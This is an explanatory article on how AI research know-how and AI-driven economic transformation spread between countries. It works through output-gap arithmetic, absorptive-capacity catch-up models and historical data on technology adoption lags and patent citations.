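# How fast AI research knowledge and AI-driven economic change spread between countries

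## What spreads between countries, and why the speeds matter

The international diffusion of artificial intelligence (AI) is its spread from the countries that develop it to the rest of the world. Both the knowledge of how to build advanced AI systems and the use of those systems to automate work can spread, and they may spread at different speeds. Economists have long studied how earlier technologies moved between countries, but AI has drawn particular attention because of how much it might change. The title of *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), a White House paper by the Council of Economic Advisers, alludes to the Industrial Revolution, when industrialising nations began to grow faster than the rest of the world. Before then, most economies had grown at a similarly slow rate. The paper examines whether AI could cause a second such divergence.

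Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The leader is the country with the most capable AI or the most automated economy, and a follower is any country behind it. A country can lead in AI capability and follow in automation, or the reverse.

### Know-how, models, use and production

Discussions of which country is "ahead in AI" often run together four things: research know-how, finished models, AI use, and production reorganised around AI.

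Research know-how is what a developer must know to build an advanced AI system. Papers and published code contain some of it. The rest is practical skill, such as working out why a training run has gone wrong, and people mostly learn it by working beside someone who has it.

Developers make a model by applying that know-how to data and compute, the computing power used to train, test and run AI models. Models cross borders more easily than know-how does. Many developers keep their models on their own servers and rent out access, which they can withdraw. Others release open-weight models, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek's R1, both from 2025. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. A hospital that downloads R1 has a capable model that nobody can take back, but downloading it does not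 teach the staff how to train a better one.

AI use means how many people and firms use AI, and how heavily. It can grow quickly, since an accountant needs only a phone and an internet connection to start asking a chatbot to redraft emails. Reorganising production takes much more. For example, a firm might rebuild its accounts department so that AI agents process the invoices and people deal only with the exceptions. Economic transformation means reorganisation of this kind across a whole economy, including factories, so that machines do a growing share of tasks and output rises.

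*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, makes similar distinctions. Its model of two competing blocs tracks separate gaps in the quality of their AI systems, in how far each bloc has deployed AI in production, and in the hardware available to run it. The study uses a single measure of technological quality, while the list above separates know-how from AI models. This separation helps in analysing catch-up, because a follower that depends on a foreign model may lose access to the next version but will keep what its own engineers have learned.

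The United States shows how far a country's standing can differ from one of these to another. Every model at the frontier of AI capability since 2023 has come from the United States, according to Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Yet the country ranked 21st in the world for AI use in Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). In that quarter, 31.3% of its working-age population used generative AI, less than half the rate in the United Arab Emirates (70.1%) or Singapore (63.4%). An article in the Dubai newspaper Al Bayan, *الإمارات تتصدر استخدام الذكاء الاصطناعي التوليدي عالمياً بنسبة 73.3 %* (2026), gave the next quarter's figures as 33% for the United States and 73.3% for the Emirates.

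Microsoft's percentages are estimates of the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product at all during the period. Microsoft bases them on usage data from its own software, adjusted for each country's internet access and mix of devices. A person who asked one question counts the same as a programmer who runs AI agents all day. The ranking is therefore good evidence that a country can lead in building models without leading in their use, but it does not show that the Emirates have gone further than the United States in reorganising production.

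For production, robots are a more direct but partial sign. According to the summary of Stanford University's 2026 AI Index that accompanies Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026), the United States leads in notable models and private investment, while China leads in scientific publications and robots. If factory automation turns out to matter more for output than having the best model, China could lead the economic transformation while following in AI research.

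### The race between copying and growth

A leader has to discover new methods, which is slow and expensive, while a follower can copy them. This is why poorer countries have sometimes grown much faster than rich ones. But while the follower is copying, the leader is also using its AI, and if AI speeds up growth a great deal, the leader's economy may become many times larger before the follower acquires the know-how.

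*Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, weighs these two forces against each other. It concludes that the case for the leader pulling away is fairly strong and that copying is the most convincing objection. The essay describes itself as speculative, and its greatest uncertainty is how strong and how fast copying would be after such AI arrives.

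The order of events matters because a large economy helps a country stay ahead. A follower that gets the know-how before the leader's growth arrives starts its own transformation only modestly behind. If the growth comes first, the follower has to compete with a country that can outspend it many times over on chips, power stations and research. In Sytsma's bad case for the follower, widening income gaps loosen the constraints on the leader and tighten those on the follower, until no policy open to the follower can help it catch up in time. In the more hopeful view, which Sytsma associates with the economics of earlier technologies, rivals invest and imitate, early leads shrink, and the only real uncertainty is how long that takes.

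### From a time lag to an output gap

Two measures describe how far a follower is behind the leader. The time lag is how much later the follower reaches the same level as the leader. The output gap is the ratio of the leader's output to the follower's at a given moment. The same time lag can mean a small output gap or a very large one, depending on how fast the economy is growing.

Suppose that the leader's output doubles every *d* months. Starting from Y₀, it is then Y₀ × 2^(t/d) after *t* months. Suppose also that the follower travels the same path *L* months later, so that its output today is what the leader's was *L* months ago, or Y₀ × 2^((t−L)/d). Dividing the first expression by the second gives

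output gap = 2^(L/d).

The exponent is the number of times the leader's economy doubles during the lag. For example, the lag might be seven months, the average by which Chinese models have trailed American ones on the ECI. Forethought notes that in recent history countries have doubled their output roughly every 30 years, or 360 months. At that pace the gap is 2^(7/360), or about 1.014, so the leader's output is 1.4% larger. If output doubled every year, the leader's economy would be 1.5 times as large. If output doubled every month, it would double seven times during the lag, and the leader's economy would be 128 times as large. The table adds a lag of two years for comparison.

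| Output doubles every | Growth in a year | Output gap at a 7-month lag | Output gap at a 2-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 2.3% | 1.014 | 1.05 |
| 10 years | 7.2% | 1.04 | 1.15 |
| 1 year | 100% | 1.5 | 4 |
| 6 months | 300% | 2.2 | 16 |
| 1 month | about 4,100-fold | 128 | about 17 million |

This calculation assumes that the countries would be the same size without the lag. For countries of different sizes, the formula gives the gap in output per person, or the factor by which the lag multiplies the existing difference in size.

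If growth is steady and the lag is fixed, the ratio between leader and follower stays constant. A follower seven months behind an economy that doubles yearly is behind by a factor of 1.5 now and will be in ten years. The gap widens only if growth speeds up while the lag stays the same, or if the lag lengthens. Even when the gap is a factor of 128, the follower reaches the leader's present level in seven months, provided it can stay on the same growth path. The danger is what the leader could do with so large an advantage during those months, including knocking the follower off that path.

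Since only the ratio of *L* to *d* matters, the gap depends on whether copying would speed up along with growth. A comment on the forum LessWrong about Forethought's essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argues that it would not. Spying, leaks and the dismantling of foreign products happen at an ordinary human pace, the commenter writes, even if the leader is progressing at 100 times the normal speed. In the formula, a hundredfold speed-up cuts the doubling time from 30 years to 3.6 months, so an unchanged seven-month lag produces an almost fourfold gap. One reply is that in such a fast-moving economy, new products would reach foreign buyers sooner, and the follower's engineers would have capable AI to help take them apart. If the lag also shrank a hundredfold, to about two days, the gap would stay at 1.4%. The truth could lie anywhere between these cases, and there is no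 direct evidence because no economy has grown that fast.

### When output does not follow capability at once

The worked figures treat a lag between AI models as a lag between economies. This assumes that a country gets the full gain in output from a better model as soon as it has the model. Past technologies took longer to raise output. According to the Council of Economic Advisers, much of the productivity growth of the 1990s came from technological investments made in the 1970s and 1980s. The delay arose because businesses first had to adopt the technology and then adapt their operations to it. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) cites work by Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson on what they call the productivity J-curve, in which a technology with many uses can require large investments in organisation and other intangible assets before any measured gain appears. The statistics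 do not record these investments at first.

A delay of this kind changes the output gap only if it differs between the two countries. If both take ten years to turn a new capability into output, the follower's output is still seven months behind. The lag to put into the formula is therefore the lag in capability, plus the follower's delay in putting AI to work, minus the leader's delay.

Suppose a follower country obtains a model seven months after the leader but needs only one year to reorganise production around it, while the leader needs two. The follower then reaches each level of output five months before the leader, and if output doubles every year, the follower's is about a third larger. If instead the follower needs two years and the leader one, the follower is 19 months behind and the leader's output is three times as large. A one-year difference in adoption therefore outweighs the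 seven-month delay in obtaining the model, and the American figures on AI use suggest that differences in adoption can favour a country without its own frontier models.

*Decisive Economic Advantage*, an online summary of Sytsma's study, also suggests that the leader may not need to win the race at the frontier to gain a decisive advantage, because winning the races in deployment and infrastructure may be enough. Forethought's essay describes how frontier development and deployment could happen in different countries. AI systems built in the United States might instruct workers in Germany on how to make robots in existing German factories. The know-how for building the AI would stay in the United States, while Germany would gain the new production and part of the income from it.

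### How much faster growth might become

Economists disagree about whether AI will speed up growth much. The Council of Economic Advisers collected estimates of how much AI would raise the level of US output over ten years. They run from about 1%, the low end of a range by the economist Daron Acemoglu, to 45%, the top of a range by Aldasoro and colleagues. These estimates are based on AI replacing human labour only in part. Growth is far faster in a 2001 paper by the economist Robin Hanson, in which machines can do every human task and the economy grows by 45% a year.

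The forecasts differ more because of assumptions about the technology than because of economics. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) attributes the difference largely to the fact that AI researchers expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the intellectual work that people can, while most economists do not. But some people expect AGI and still doubt the growth forecasts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) calls them economic skeptics. They may expect AGI early or late, but they don't expect it to transform the economy until the 2040s or later. One reason for doubt is that if some tasks are hard to automate, they limit the output of everything that depends on them, however cheap the other tasks become. Forethought, which thinks very fast growth is plausible, acknowledges that most economists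 do not expect AGI to accelerate growth significantly.

Much of the argument that followers will be left behind for good therefore depends on growth that most economists do not forecast. By the formula, if AI added 45% to output over ten years, on top of the usual doubling every 30 years, a follower seven months behind would face a gap of less than 4%. At Hanson's growth rate of 45% a year, the gap would be about 24%, which is serious but smaller than many existing income differences between rich countries. A seven-month lag would produce a tenfold gap only if output doubled about every nine weeks.

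## Economic models of how follower countries catch up

The output gaps calculated above assume a given time lag. Economic models of catch-up derive that lag from how fast the follower copies and how fast the leader advances. These models go back to the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron, whose *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective* (1962) is usually cited as the source of the "advantage of backwardness", the idea that the further behind a country is, the more it can copy and the faster it can grow. Catch-up growth is growth that exceeds the leader's because of copying.

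Taken alone, the idea implies that the poorest countries should grow fastest, but many of them fell further behind in the second half of the twentieth century. Economists therefore added absorptive capacity to their models. This is a country's ability to use foreign knowledge, and it depends on the country's skills, firms, infrastructure and institutions.

### Copying a share of what is left to learn

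The standard model of absorptive capacity comes from Nelson and Phelps's *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth* (1966). Their evidence was from American farms, where better-educated farmers took up new methods earlier. They thought schooling helped farmers judge the claims in farm journals and from seed companies, and that a farmer with less schooling was prudent to wait until a neighbour had succeeded with the method. They conceded that part of the correlation might be spurious, since prosperous and progressive families could better afford to educate their children.

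In the model, T is frontier knowledge, meaning the techniques that would be in use if new ideas spread instantly, and A is the knowledge that the follower actually uses. Each year the follower takes up a fraction φ of the difference. Its knowledge therefore grows at the rate

growth of A = φ(T − A)/A.

The fraction φ is absorptive capacity, which rises with education. T grows at a constant rate g. If A grows more slowly than T, the gap widens, but a wider gap leaves more to copy and so raises the growth of A. This continues until both grow at g. Setting φ(T/A − 1) equal to g gives the gap at which the follower settles:

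T/A = 1 + g/φ.

Suppose φ is 10% a year. If the frontier grows at 2%, the gap settles at 1.2, so the leader has 20% more knowledge than the follower. If the frontier grows at 18%, the rate in the simulations of late AI adoption below, the gap settles at 2.8. The follower is then much further behind, but it also grows at 18% a year.

These gaps convert into time lags. At 2% growth, the frontier takes 9.1 years to grow by a factor of 1.2, so the follower now uses what was frontier knowledge 9.1 years ago. At 18% growth, the frontier needs only 5.7 years to grow by a factor of 2.8. Faster growth thus shortens the lag while widening the gap. (When growth is slow, the lag is close to 1/φ, or ten years here, so measured adoption lags, the years between a technology's invention and its first use in a country, are a rough guide to φ.)

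This puts the model between the two sides of the dispute over whether copying would speed up along with growth. If copying sped up in full proportion to growth, the lag would fall to one year and the gap would stay at 1.2. If the lag stayed at 9.1 years, the gap would be 5.2. Nelson and Phelps started with such a fixed lag but found it unsatisfactory, reasoning that a firm with many profitable techniques still to adopt should adopt them faster.

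### A ceiling on the speed of copying

In another version of the model, copying has a top speed. It is associated with Benhabib and Spiegel (2002), in *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion*, who treated the country with the highest productivity as the frontier and all others as followers. In its simplest form, for a follower that invents nothing itself, the equation is

growth of A = φ(1 − A/T).

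This is the logistic equation, which also describes how an infection spreads through a population. The term in brackets cannot exceed 1, so the follower never grows faster than φ. The follower can hold a constant share of frontier knowledge, equal to 1 − g/φ, only if g is below φ. With φ at 10% and the frontier growing at 2%, that share is 80%. If the frontier grows at 18% instead, the follower cannot keep pace however much there is to copy, and its share shrinks towards zero.

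The two equations give nearly the same growth when the follower is close to the leader, but very different growth when it is far behind. Suppose a country has 1% of frontier knowledge and φ is 10%. Its knowledge grows at 990% a year under the Nelson–Phelps equation, because it takes up a tenth of everything it lacks, however little it already knows. It grows at 9.9% under the logistic equation, because the amount it can take up also depends on what it has. Benhabib and Spiegel suggest that technologies far ahead of a country's own are harder to adopt. A technique that suits a country with plenty of machinery and engineers may be of little use to one that has neither.

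The table shows what happens if a follower has settled at its steady gap under 2% growth and frontier growth then rises to 18%, with φ still at 10%.

| Years after the speed-up | Gap (T/A), Nelson–Phelps | Gap (T/A), logistic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 2.6 | 4.3 |
| 20 | 2.8 | 11 |
| 50 | 2.8 | 135 |

Even in the right-hand column, the follower's knowledge grows at almost 10% a year and doubles about every seven years, which would be exceptionally fast by today's standards. The follower falls behind only because the leader's knowledge doubles about every four years.

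A follower that also does its own research can keep up with less copying, because its copying rate has to exceed only the difference between the leader's rate of innovation and its own.

### Which version fits the record

Benhabib and Spiegel tested the two versions on 84 countries from 1960 to 1995. They measured total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain, and human capital, using average years of schooling. Their general equation has a shape parameter *s*, which is −1 for the Nelson–Phelps form and 1 for the logistic. A follower's growth has a ceiling only if *s* is above zero.

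An earlier version of *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion* (2005) used schooling in 1960 to estimate *s* at 2.3 and 3.2, depending on whether the equation had a constant term. With average schooling over the whole period, both estimates were about 1.2. All four are more than two standard errors above −1, the value implied by the Nelson–Phelps form, so that form fits badly. It is less certain that *s* is above zero, because the first two estimates are significantly above zero only at the 10% level and the other two are not significantly above zero. The final version also favoured the logistic form.

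By their preferred equation, a country needed an average of 1.78 years of schooling in 1960 to raise its productivity faster than the United States. Of the 27 countries below that line, 22 grew more slowly than the United States over the next 35 years, and 44 of the 57 above it grew faster. The threshold fits the growth record well, but it was estimated from that same record, so the fit doesn't show that it can predict growth. Other versions of the equation put the threshold between 1.3 and 2.8 years, and India, Indonesia and Botswana started below the line but still caught up somewhat. By 1995 the threshold had risen to 1.95 years because Americans had become better educated, but only Mali, Mozambique, Nepal and Niger were still below it.

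American productivity grew only 1.5% a year in this period, so the data don't show that nearly every country could now keep up with a leader transformed by AI. If there is a ceiling on how fast followers' productivity can grow, a leader growing fast enough would leave well-educated countries behind too. In the logistic versions, the coefficients imply that a country with an average of ten years of schooling could raise its productivity by at most 3% to 4% a year. Productivity in Singapore and Taiwan, the fastest followers in the sample, grew 4.3% a year.

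By this standard, a φ of 10% is high. South Korea had about a quarter of American productivity in 1960. With φ at 10%, the Nelson–Phelps equation implies initial growth of 29% a year, but South Korea averaged 4%. The true gaps at 18% growth could therefore be considerably wider than those in the table, unless AI makes copying much faster than in the past.

### If AI speeds up copying too

AI would probably raise φ, because a follower's engineers could use it to read foreign research, write software and work out how a product was made. In both equations the steady gap depends only on the ratio of g to φ, so the gap would not change if AI raised both ninefold, with g going from 2% to 18% and φ from 10% to 90%. The next table gives the steady gaps for smaller increases in φ, with the frontier growing at 18%.

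| Absorptive capacity (φ) | Gap (T/A), Nelson–Phelps | Gap (T/A), logistic |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8 | grows without limit |
| 20% | 1.9 | 10 |
| 30% | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 1.2 | 1.25 |

In the logistic case, raising φ to 20%, just above g, stops the follower from falling further and further behind but still leaves it with a tenth of the leader's knowledge. Raising it to 30% cuts the gap by three quarters. These gains might not last if growth is superexponential, meaning that the percentage rate itself keeps rising, because g would eventually exceed any constant φ.

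Nelson and Phelps showed that absorptive capacity is worth more when technology advances faster. In their model, doubling φ from 10% to 20% raises the follower's long-run knowledge by 9% if the frontier grows at 2%, and by 47% if it grows at 18%. If the frontier does not advance, education has no lasting benefit in this model, because even a slow learner eventually catches up. A country that expects transformative AI to be developed elsewhere therefore has more reason to invest in its ability to copy, even if it has no hope of leading.

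### A threshold in capital

Schooling is one possible limit on copying. In *Knowledge gaps, convergence, and growth*, Parello and Venturini (2025) model another, a shortage of physical capital such as machinery and buildings. They assume that countries learn by investing, so capital per worker also measures what a country knows. Firms in a follower country can add the leader's knowledge to their own, but must pay to adapt it. This cost, as a share of output, rises in proportion to the ratio of the leader's capital per worker to the follower's. The benefit also rises with this ratio, but by less and less, so adapting foreign technology is worth the cost only when the ratio is within a certain range.

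For example, the United States had about 67 times as much capital per worker as China in 1978. With the paper's parameter values, adapting American technology at that ratio raises a firm's output by 19% and costs 3% of output, which leaves profits about 3% higher. Above a ratio of 84, adapting is no longer profitable, so the follower has to rely on its own investment and falls steadily behind. Firms also stop adapting once the ratio falls to 1.05, because little is left to learn, and the follower stays about 5% poorer permanently.

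Parello and Venturini then looked for such a threshold in data from 1950 to 2019. They found that a capital gap was associated with faster catch-up only in countries with more than about 23% as much capital per person as the United States. Federico and Parello (2025), in *Productive Public Spending, Knowledge Spillovers and Convergence*, used a different method on 110 countries and put the threshold at a fifth of the American level. They also found that public investment raised growth only in countries below the threshold, which suggests that governments can help a poor country reach it.

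The estimate of 4.3 is hard to reconcile with the 84 in the model. China is also hard to explain, because by Parello and Venturini's account it crossed the estimated threshold only in the early 2010s, after three decades of rapid growth. Either investment produced most of that growth without much help from foreign knowledge, or the threshold is less of a barrier than the estimate implies. Parello and Venturini also found that the effect of capital did not depend on schooling or patents, whereas in Benhabib and Spiegel's model schooling determines whether a country catches up. Countries with a lot of capital per head usually have more schooling as well, so it is difficult to tell from national statistics which one matters.

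If the capital threshold is real, fast growth in the leading country could push followers back across it. Suppose a follower has a third of the leader's capital per head, and its capital grows at 10% a year while the leader's grows at 18%, as data centres, robots and power stations multiply. The ratio of the leader's capital per head to the follower's passes 4.3 after four and a half years. Parello and Venturini note that a country can fall too far behind in this way even after a period of catching up. But their model does not treat software and other intangible assets separately, and a trained AI model is an intangible asset that a poor country may be able to download for free.

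### Human capital and AI

*Relative Development and the Intelligence Divide* (Imam and Temple, 2026), a working paper from the International Monetary Fund, applies the theory of absorptive capacity to AI. It sorts countries into four groups by their productivity relative to the United States and counts how often they moved between groups in five-year steps from 1960 to 2015. A country in the lowest group had an 11.4% chance of moving up in any five years, which means an average wait of 44 years. The same calculation gives 32 years for human capital and 16 for physical capital, so poor countries got machines and schools sooner than they learned to produce efficiently with them.

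Countries with below-median human capital took an average of 79 years to leave the lowest productivity group, while those above the median took 28. Imam and Temple treat human capital as a marker for a range of strengths, including good management, reliable infrastructure and access to finance, and do not claim that schooling caused the difference. Once they allowed for each country's exact starting productivity and income, human capital hardly helped to predict which countries would leave the group, though it still predicted productivity growth over the following five years.

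This helps to explain why Benhabib and Spiegel (1994), in *The role of human capital in economic development*, found that human capital, such as education, added little to growth when they counted it as an input to production, like machinery, but did matter for productivity growth. Imam and Temple likewise find that the mix of skilled and unskilled workers accounts for little of the productivity gap between countries at any one time. Education seems to matter more for how fast a country learns than for how much it produces today.

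In these models, AI that augments skills has a different effect from AI that spreads know-how. AI that makes skilled workers more productive brings the largest gains to countries that already have many of them, so it can raise output everywhere without helping any country catch up. AI that makes it easier to learn, test and adapt foreign methods, for example by translating technical documents or diagnosing faults in a production line, would raise φ. That narrows the gap only if the AI works in the countries with the weakest absorptive capacity.

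In Imam and Temple's scenarios, 48% of countries are in the lowest productivity group after a century if past patterns continue. If AI makes it easier for countries at every level to move up, the share falls to 34% and the average wait to leave the group drops from 44 years to 29. If only the countries with stronger human capital benefit, the share rises to 55% and the average wait to 59 years. Imam and Temple chose the size of these effects, so the figures illustrate the mechanism and do not predict what AI will do.

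The spread of earlier digital technology gives some reason for caution. The average wait in the lowest group was 38 years before 1995 and 56 years afterwards, even though computers and the internet were reaching far more countries. The difference is not statistically significant, but there is no sign that access alone helped. Mobile phones did help fishermen in Kerala, in southern India, because they could compare market prices before deciding where to land their catch. Tractors in sub-Saharan Africa, however, often stood idle for lack of fuel, credit or repair shops.

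### When AI does the absorbing

In all this work, people absorb the foreign knowledge. But an AI system that could read the technical literature, plan a factory and instruct its workers would do much of the engineering and managerial work that φ now depends on. Average schooling would then be a poor guide to which countries can catch up, and the thresholds estimated from twentieth-century data might not apply.

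A follower's absorptive capacity, φ, would instead depend on which AI it could use. If a country had to rely on AI it had built itself, that AI would weaken relative to the frontier as the country fell behind. Catch-up might then follow something like the logistic path, because the logistic equation is the Nelson–Phelps equation with φ multiplied by A/T, the follower's share of frontier knowledge. With access to the leader's newest models, φ would improve as the frontier advanced, and the gap could stay small even under very fast growth, but the leader could reduce φ at any time by withdrawing access. An open-weight model would avoid that risk, but it would not improve as the frontier advanced.

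The models also treat the frontier's growth rate, g, as independent of the follower, and mostly as a fixed number. If AI did the leader's research, g would depend on how much compute the leader could afford, and a wide output gap would make the frontier move faster. The models don't cover who receives the income either. Imam and Temple expressly set aside job losses, the ownership of capital and cross-border profits, although these would determine how much a country gained by running its factories on foreign AI.

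Replacing skilled workers with AI could also weaken absorptive capacity in the long run. Engineers learn much of their trade by adapting and repairing imported technology. If AI took over that work, φ would be high while the AI was available, but fewer people would learn to do the work themselves. A country that then lost access to the AI could be worse at copying technology than before it adopted AI.

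## Statistics on how past technologies and research knowledge spread

Economists have used two methods to measure how fast follower countries have copied in practice, which the models of catch-up leave open. They have tracked how much countries used particular technologies, from cotton spindles to the internet, and they have followed research knowledge through patents' citations of the earlier inventions they build on.

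### Dating a technology's arrival from its usage curve

Early studies of diffusion measured the share of farms or firms that had adopted a new method. This requires detailed surveys, which exist for few technologies and countries. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) instead uses national totals, such as the tonnage of ships or the number of cars, to cover 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries.

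Comin and Hobijn used the shape of each country's usage curve to estimate when it started using a technology, then subtracted the year of invention to get the adoption lag. On a logarithmic scale, the use of a new technology climbs steeply at first and then flattens. If two countries have the same income but one country's curve is still steep, that country probably started later. In an earlier version of the paper, Comin and Hobijn (2008) dated the invention of steam and motor ships to a patent of 1788, and estimated that the United States adopted them in 1813, Argentina in 1868, Japan in 1901 and Nigeria in 1959. These dates come from fitting a curve, so they need not match the year each country's first steamship was launched.

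The average lag between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country was 45 years. In the earlier version, the average lag was 4.3 years shorter for a technology invented ten years later. Comin and Hobijn calculated that differences in these lags account for at least a quarter of the differences in income per person between countries.

Two countries can get the telephone in the same year and still use it to very different extents. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) therefore estimates both when each technology arrived in a country and how intensively it was used, with a sample of 25 technologies and 139 countries. On a graph of use over time, a later arrival shifts the curve to the right and less intensive use shifts it down.

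Comin and Mestieri's measure of intensity adjusts for income, since a poor country would have fewer telephones anyway. It captures the remaining shortfall relative to the average of 17 rich countries, including Japan, that they call Western. Missing roads, scarce credit or political opposition to a technology could all lower intensity, and Comin and Mestieri did not try to separate these causes.

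### Sooner arrival, less intensive use

Across all technologies, the average lag was 42 years and the average country's intensity was 47% of the Western level. The trends are more informative than these averages, so the table gives values calculated from the trend lines that Comin and Mestieri fitted.

| Year of invention | Lag, Western countries | Lag, other countries | Intensity, other countries (Western = 100%) |
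|---|---|---|---|
| 1820 | 37 years | 79 years | 55% |
| 1900 | 20 years | 34 years | 37% |
| 1983 | 11 years | 14 years | 24% |

The lag between Western and non-Western countries in adopting new technologies shrank from 42 years to about three. But over the same period, how intensively non-Western countries used those technologies, relative to Western countries, fell by more than half.

The trend in intensity is much looser than the trend in lags, and explains only 11% of the variation in intensity outside the West. Average intensity was 83% for spindles, 34% for telephones, 27% for cars, 55% for personal computers and 47% for the internet. On these figures, intensity fell sharply between the first industrial machines and the technologies of the late nineteenth century, and has not clearly fallen since. Comin and Mestieri considered a single drop around 1860, but a steady decline fitted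 the data better. Their results for income held either way. If there was only one drop, there is less reason to expect poor countries to use AI less intensively than they used computers.

Countries can catch up in their use of each technology even if the gap between them widens from one technology to the next. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, found that countries' use of a typical technology converged by 4% a year, which closes half of a gap in 17 years. Convergence was three times faster for technologies developed since 1925. Latecomers catch up on older technologies such as the telephone while the leaders move on to newer ones.

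In the Nelson–Phelps model, the lags also give a rough estimate of φ, the follower's absorptive capacity. If the frontier grows at 2% a year, a 42-year lag implies a φ of about 1.5%. The average lag was 14 years for personal computers and six for the internet, which implies a φ of 6% and 16% respectively. The φ of 10% used in the examples above is therefore realistic for recent digital technologies but far too high for the two centuries as a whole. If the frontier grew at 18% a year, it would have 13 times the follower's knowledge with a φ of 1.5%, compared with 2.8 times with a φ of 10%.

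### From telephones to incomes

The telephone illustrates why a gap in intensity can matter more than a delay. It dates from 1876, and the average country adopted it 49 years later, in 1925. In Comin and Mestieri's model, a country's productivity with a technology is proportional to

I × e^(−γD) × [1 − e^(−γ(T−D)/(μ−1))]^(μ−1).

Here, I is intensity, D is the adoption lag, and T is the number of years since the invention. The second term accounts for the D-year gap between the newest equipment in use and the best available. The term in square brackets is small just after adoption, when a country has had time to install only a few versions of the technology. Comin and Mestieri set γ, the yearly improvement in the technology, at 0.7%, and μ at 1.3.

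Suppose the leader adopts the telephone at once, at the average Western intensity, while the follower adopts it after the average lag, at an intensity of 34%. The table shows how many times more productive the leader is with telephones than the follower.

| Source of the gap | 1930 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Lag alone | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Intensity alone | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Both | 7.4 | 4.4 |

As a follower builds up its network, its late start matters less, but low intensity continues to hold it back. Even if it had adopted the telephone on the day of its invention, it would still have been behind by a factor of three in 2000.

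Comin and Mestieri used the estimated lags and intensities to simulate countries' incomes from 1765, the year in which they assumed growth at the technological frontier jumped from 0.2% to 2% a year. In the simulation, the income gap between Western and other countries grew 2.95-fold from 1820 to 2000. The actual gap grew 3.9-fold, from a ratio of 1.9 to 7.2, so the lags and intensities account for about three quarters of the increase.

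Part of this divergence would have happened even if technology had kept spreading as it did before. With a lag of 42 years, the frontier is 9% ahead of a follower when it grows at 0.2% a year, but 2.3 times the follower's level when it grows at 2%. When Comin and Mestieri held lags and intensities at their pre-industrial levels throughout, the income gap still grew 2.1-fold by 2000. This is the closest historical parallel to the worry about AI, because followers lost ground by staying as slow as before while growth sped up.

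In a simulation where lags shortened as they did in reality but relative intensity stayed constant, the income ratio in 2000 was almost the same as in 1820, so shorter lags alone could have reversed the earlier divergence. By this account, incomes kept diverging in the twentieth century because relative intensity fell.

It is unclear whether low intensity caused poverty or resulted from it. The main estimates assume that demand for a technology rises in proportion to income. If it rises faster, poor countries will seem to face barriers when they just cannot afford the technology. Comin and Mestieri repeated the analysis with demand rising 1.6 to 2 times as fast as income. Relative intensity still fell by 0.44% for each year later that a technology was invented, compared with 0.50% in the main estimates. Income alone is therefore an unlikely explanation, but another factor, such as weak institutions,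 could have lowered both intensity and income.

### Mobile networks

The newest estimates suggest that the decline in intensity may have reversed. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (2026), extended the data to 31 technologies, adding solar and wind power, electric cars and three generations of mobile network. Their averages are close to the earlier ones: the lag is 41 years, and intensity in developing economies is 53% of the advanced level. Among technologies invented before 1990, intensity also fell with later invention dates, but by only 0.29% a year. Across the mobile networks it rose by 1.2% a year, and with 4G, developing economies reached 135% of the advanced level.

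However, the mobile data count everyone who lives within range of a signal, regardless of whether or how much they use it, so these figures measure arrival much better than use. For the internet, where the data count users, Fink and colleagues put the average intensity at only 44%. They also report that the United States produced more than 70% of worldwide generative AI traffic at launch and only about 25% a month later. This shows that generative AI reached other countries very quickly, but it does not show how much work people there were doing with it.

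### Where inventors cite each other

*Geographic Localization of Knowledge Spillovers as Evidenced by Patent Citations* (Jaffe, Trajtenberg and Henderson, 1993) argued that patents leave a paper trail of knowledge flows, in reply to the economist Paul Krugman, who had written that such flows leave none. The study examined about 10,000 patents that cited either American university patents from 1975 and 1980 or similar corporate patents, and looked at where the inventors of those later patents lived.

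Jaffe and colleagues found that patents citing an earlier patent came from the same country, state and metropolitan area as that patent more often than control patents did. The effect was strongest within metropolitan areas and faded over time. They paired each citing patent with a control patent from the same technical class and about the same date that did not cite the original. They used controls because a Stanford semiconductor patent, for example, may get many citations from Silicon Valley just because semiconductor engineers live there.

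Thompson and Fox-Kean objected that the roughly 400 technical classes were too broad, so a control might come from a different speciality with its own geography. When they matched patents on much finer classes, the effect within the United States disappeared. In *Knowledge spillovers and patent citations* (2019), Kwon, Lee and colleagues repeated this test on far larger samples and got the same result for patents granted in 1976. But for patents from 1986, 1996 and 2006, they found that citations were concentrated near the original even with the finest classes. This was true both within the United States and across its borders, and the effect was growing.

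Wolfgang Keller's 2002 study estimated how much a country's productivity gained from research spending in other countries, and found that the benefit halved with roughly every 1,200 kilometres of distance. Kwon and colleagues note that Keller's results also suggested that knowledge was crossing borders faster by 1995 than in 1970. They add that Griffith, Lee and Van Reenen (2011) studied the speed of citations up to 1999 and found that foreign inventors' lag behind domestic ones was shrinking.

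The longest series is in the *World Intellectual Property Report 2026*, from the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO). In the early 1970s, an invention received its first foreign citation about 2.8 years after the patent filing. By 2020, this took less than two years. These figures imply a fall of about 30%, although WIPO calls it a halving. In 1988, foreign citations took 12% longer to appear than domestic ones, and by 2020 that difference had almost vanished.

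These findings can be consistent with the growing localisation that Kwon and colleagues report, because WIPO's series records how soon the first foreign inventor cites a patent, while Kwon and colleagues compare where all the citations come from. An idea can reach someone abroad sooner even as most of the work that builds on it stays close to home. Research knowledge would then resemble the telephone, which arrived quickly but was used unevenly.

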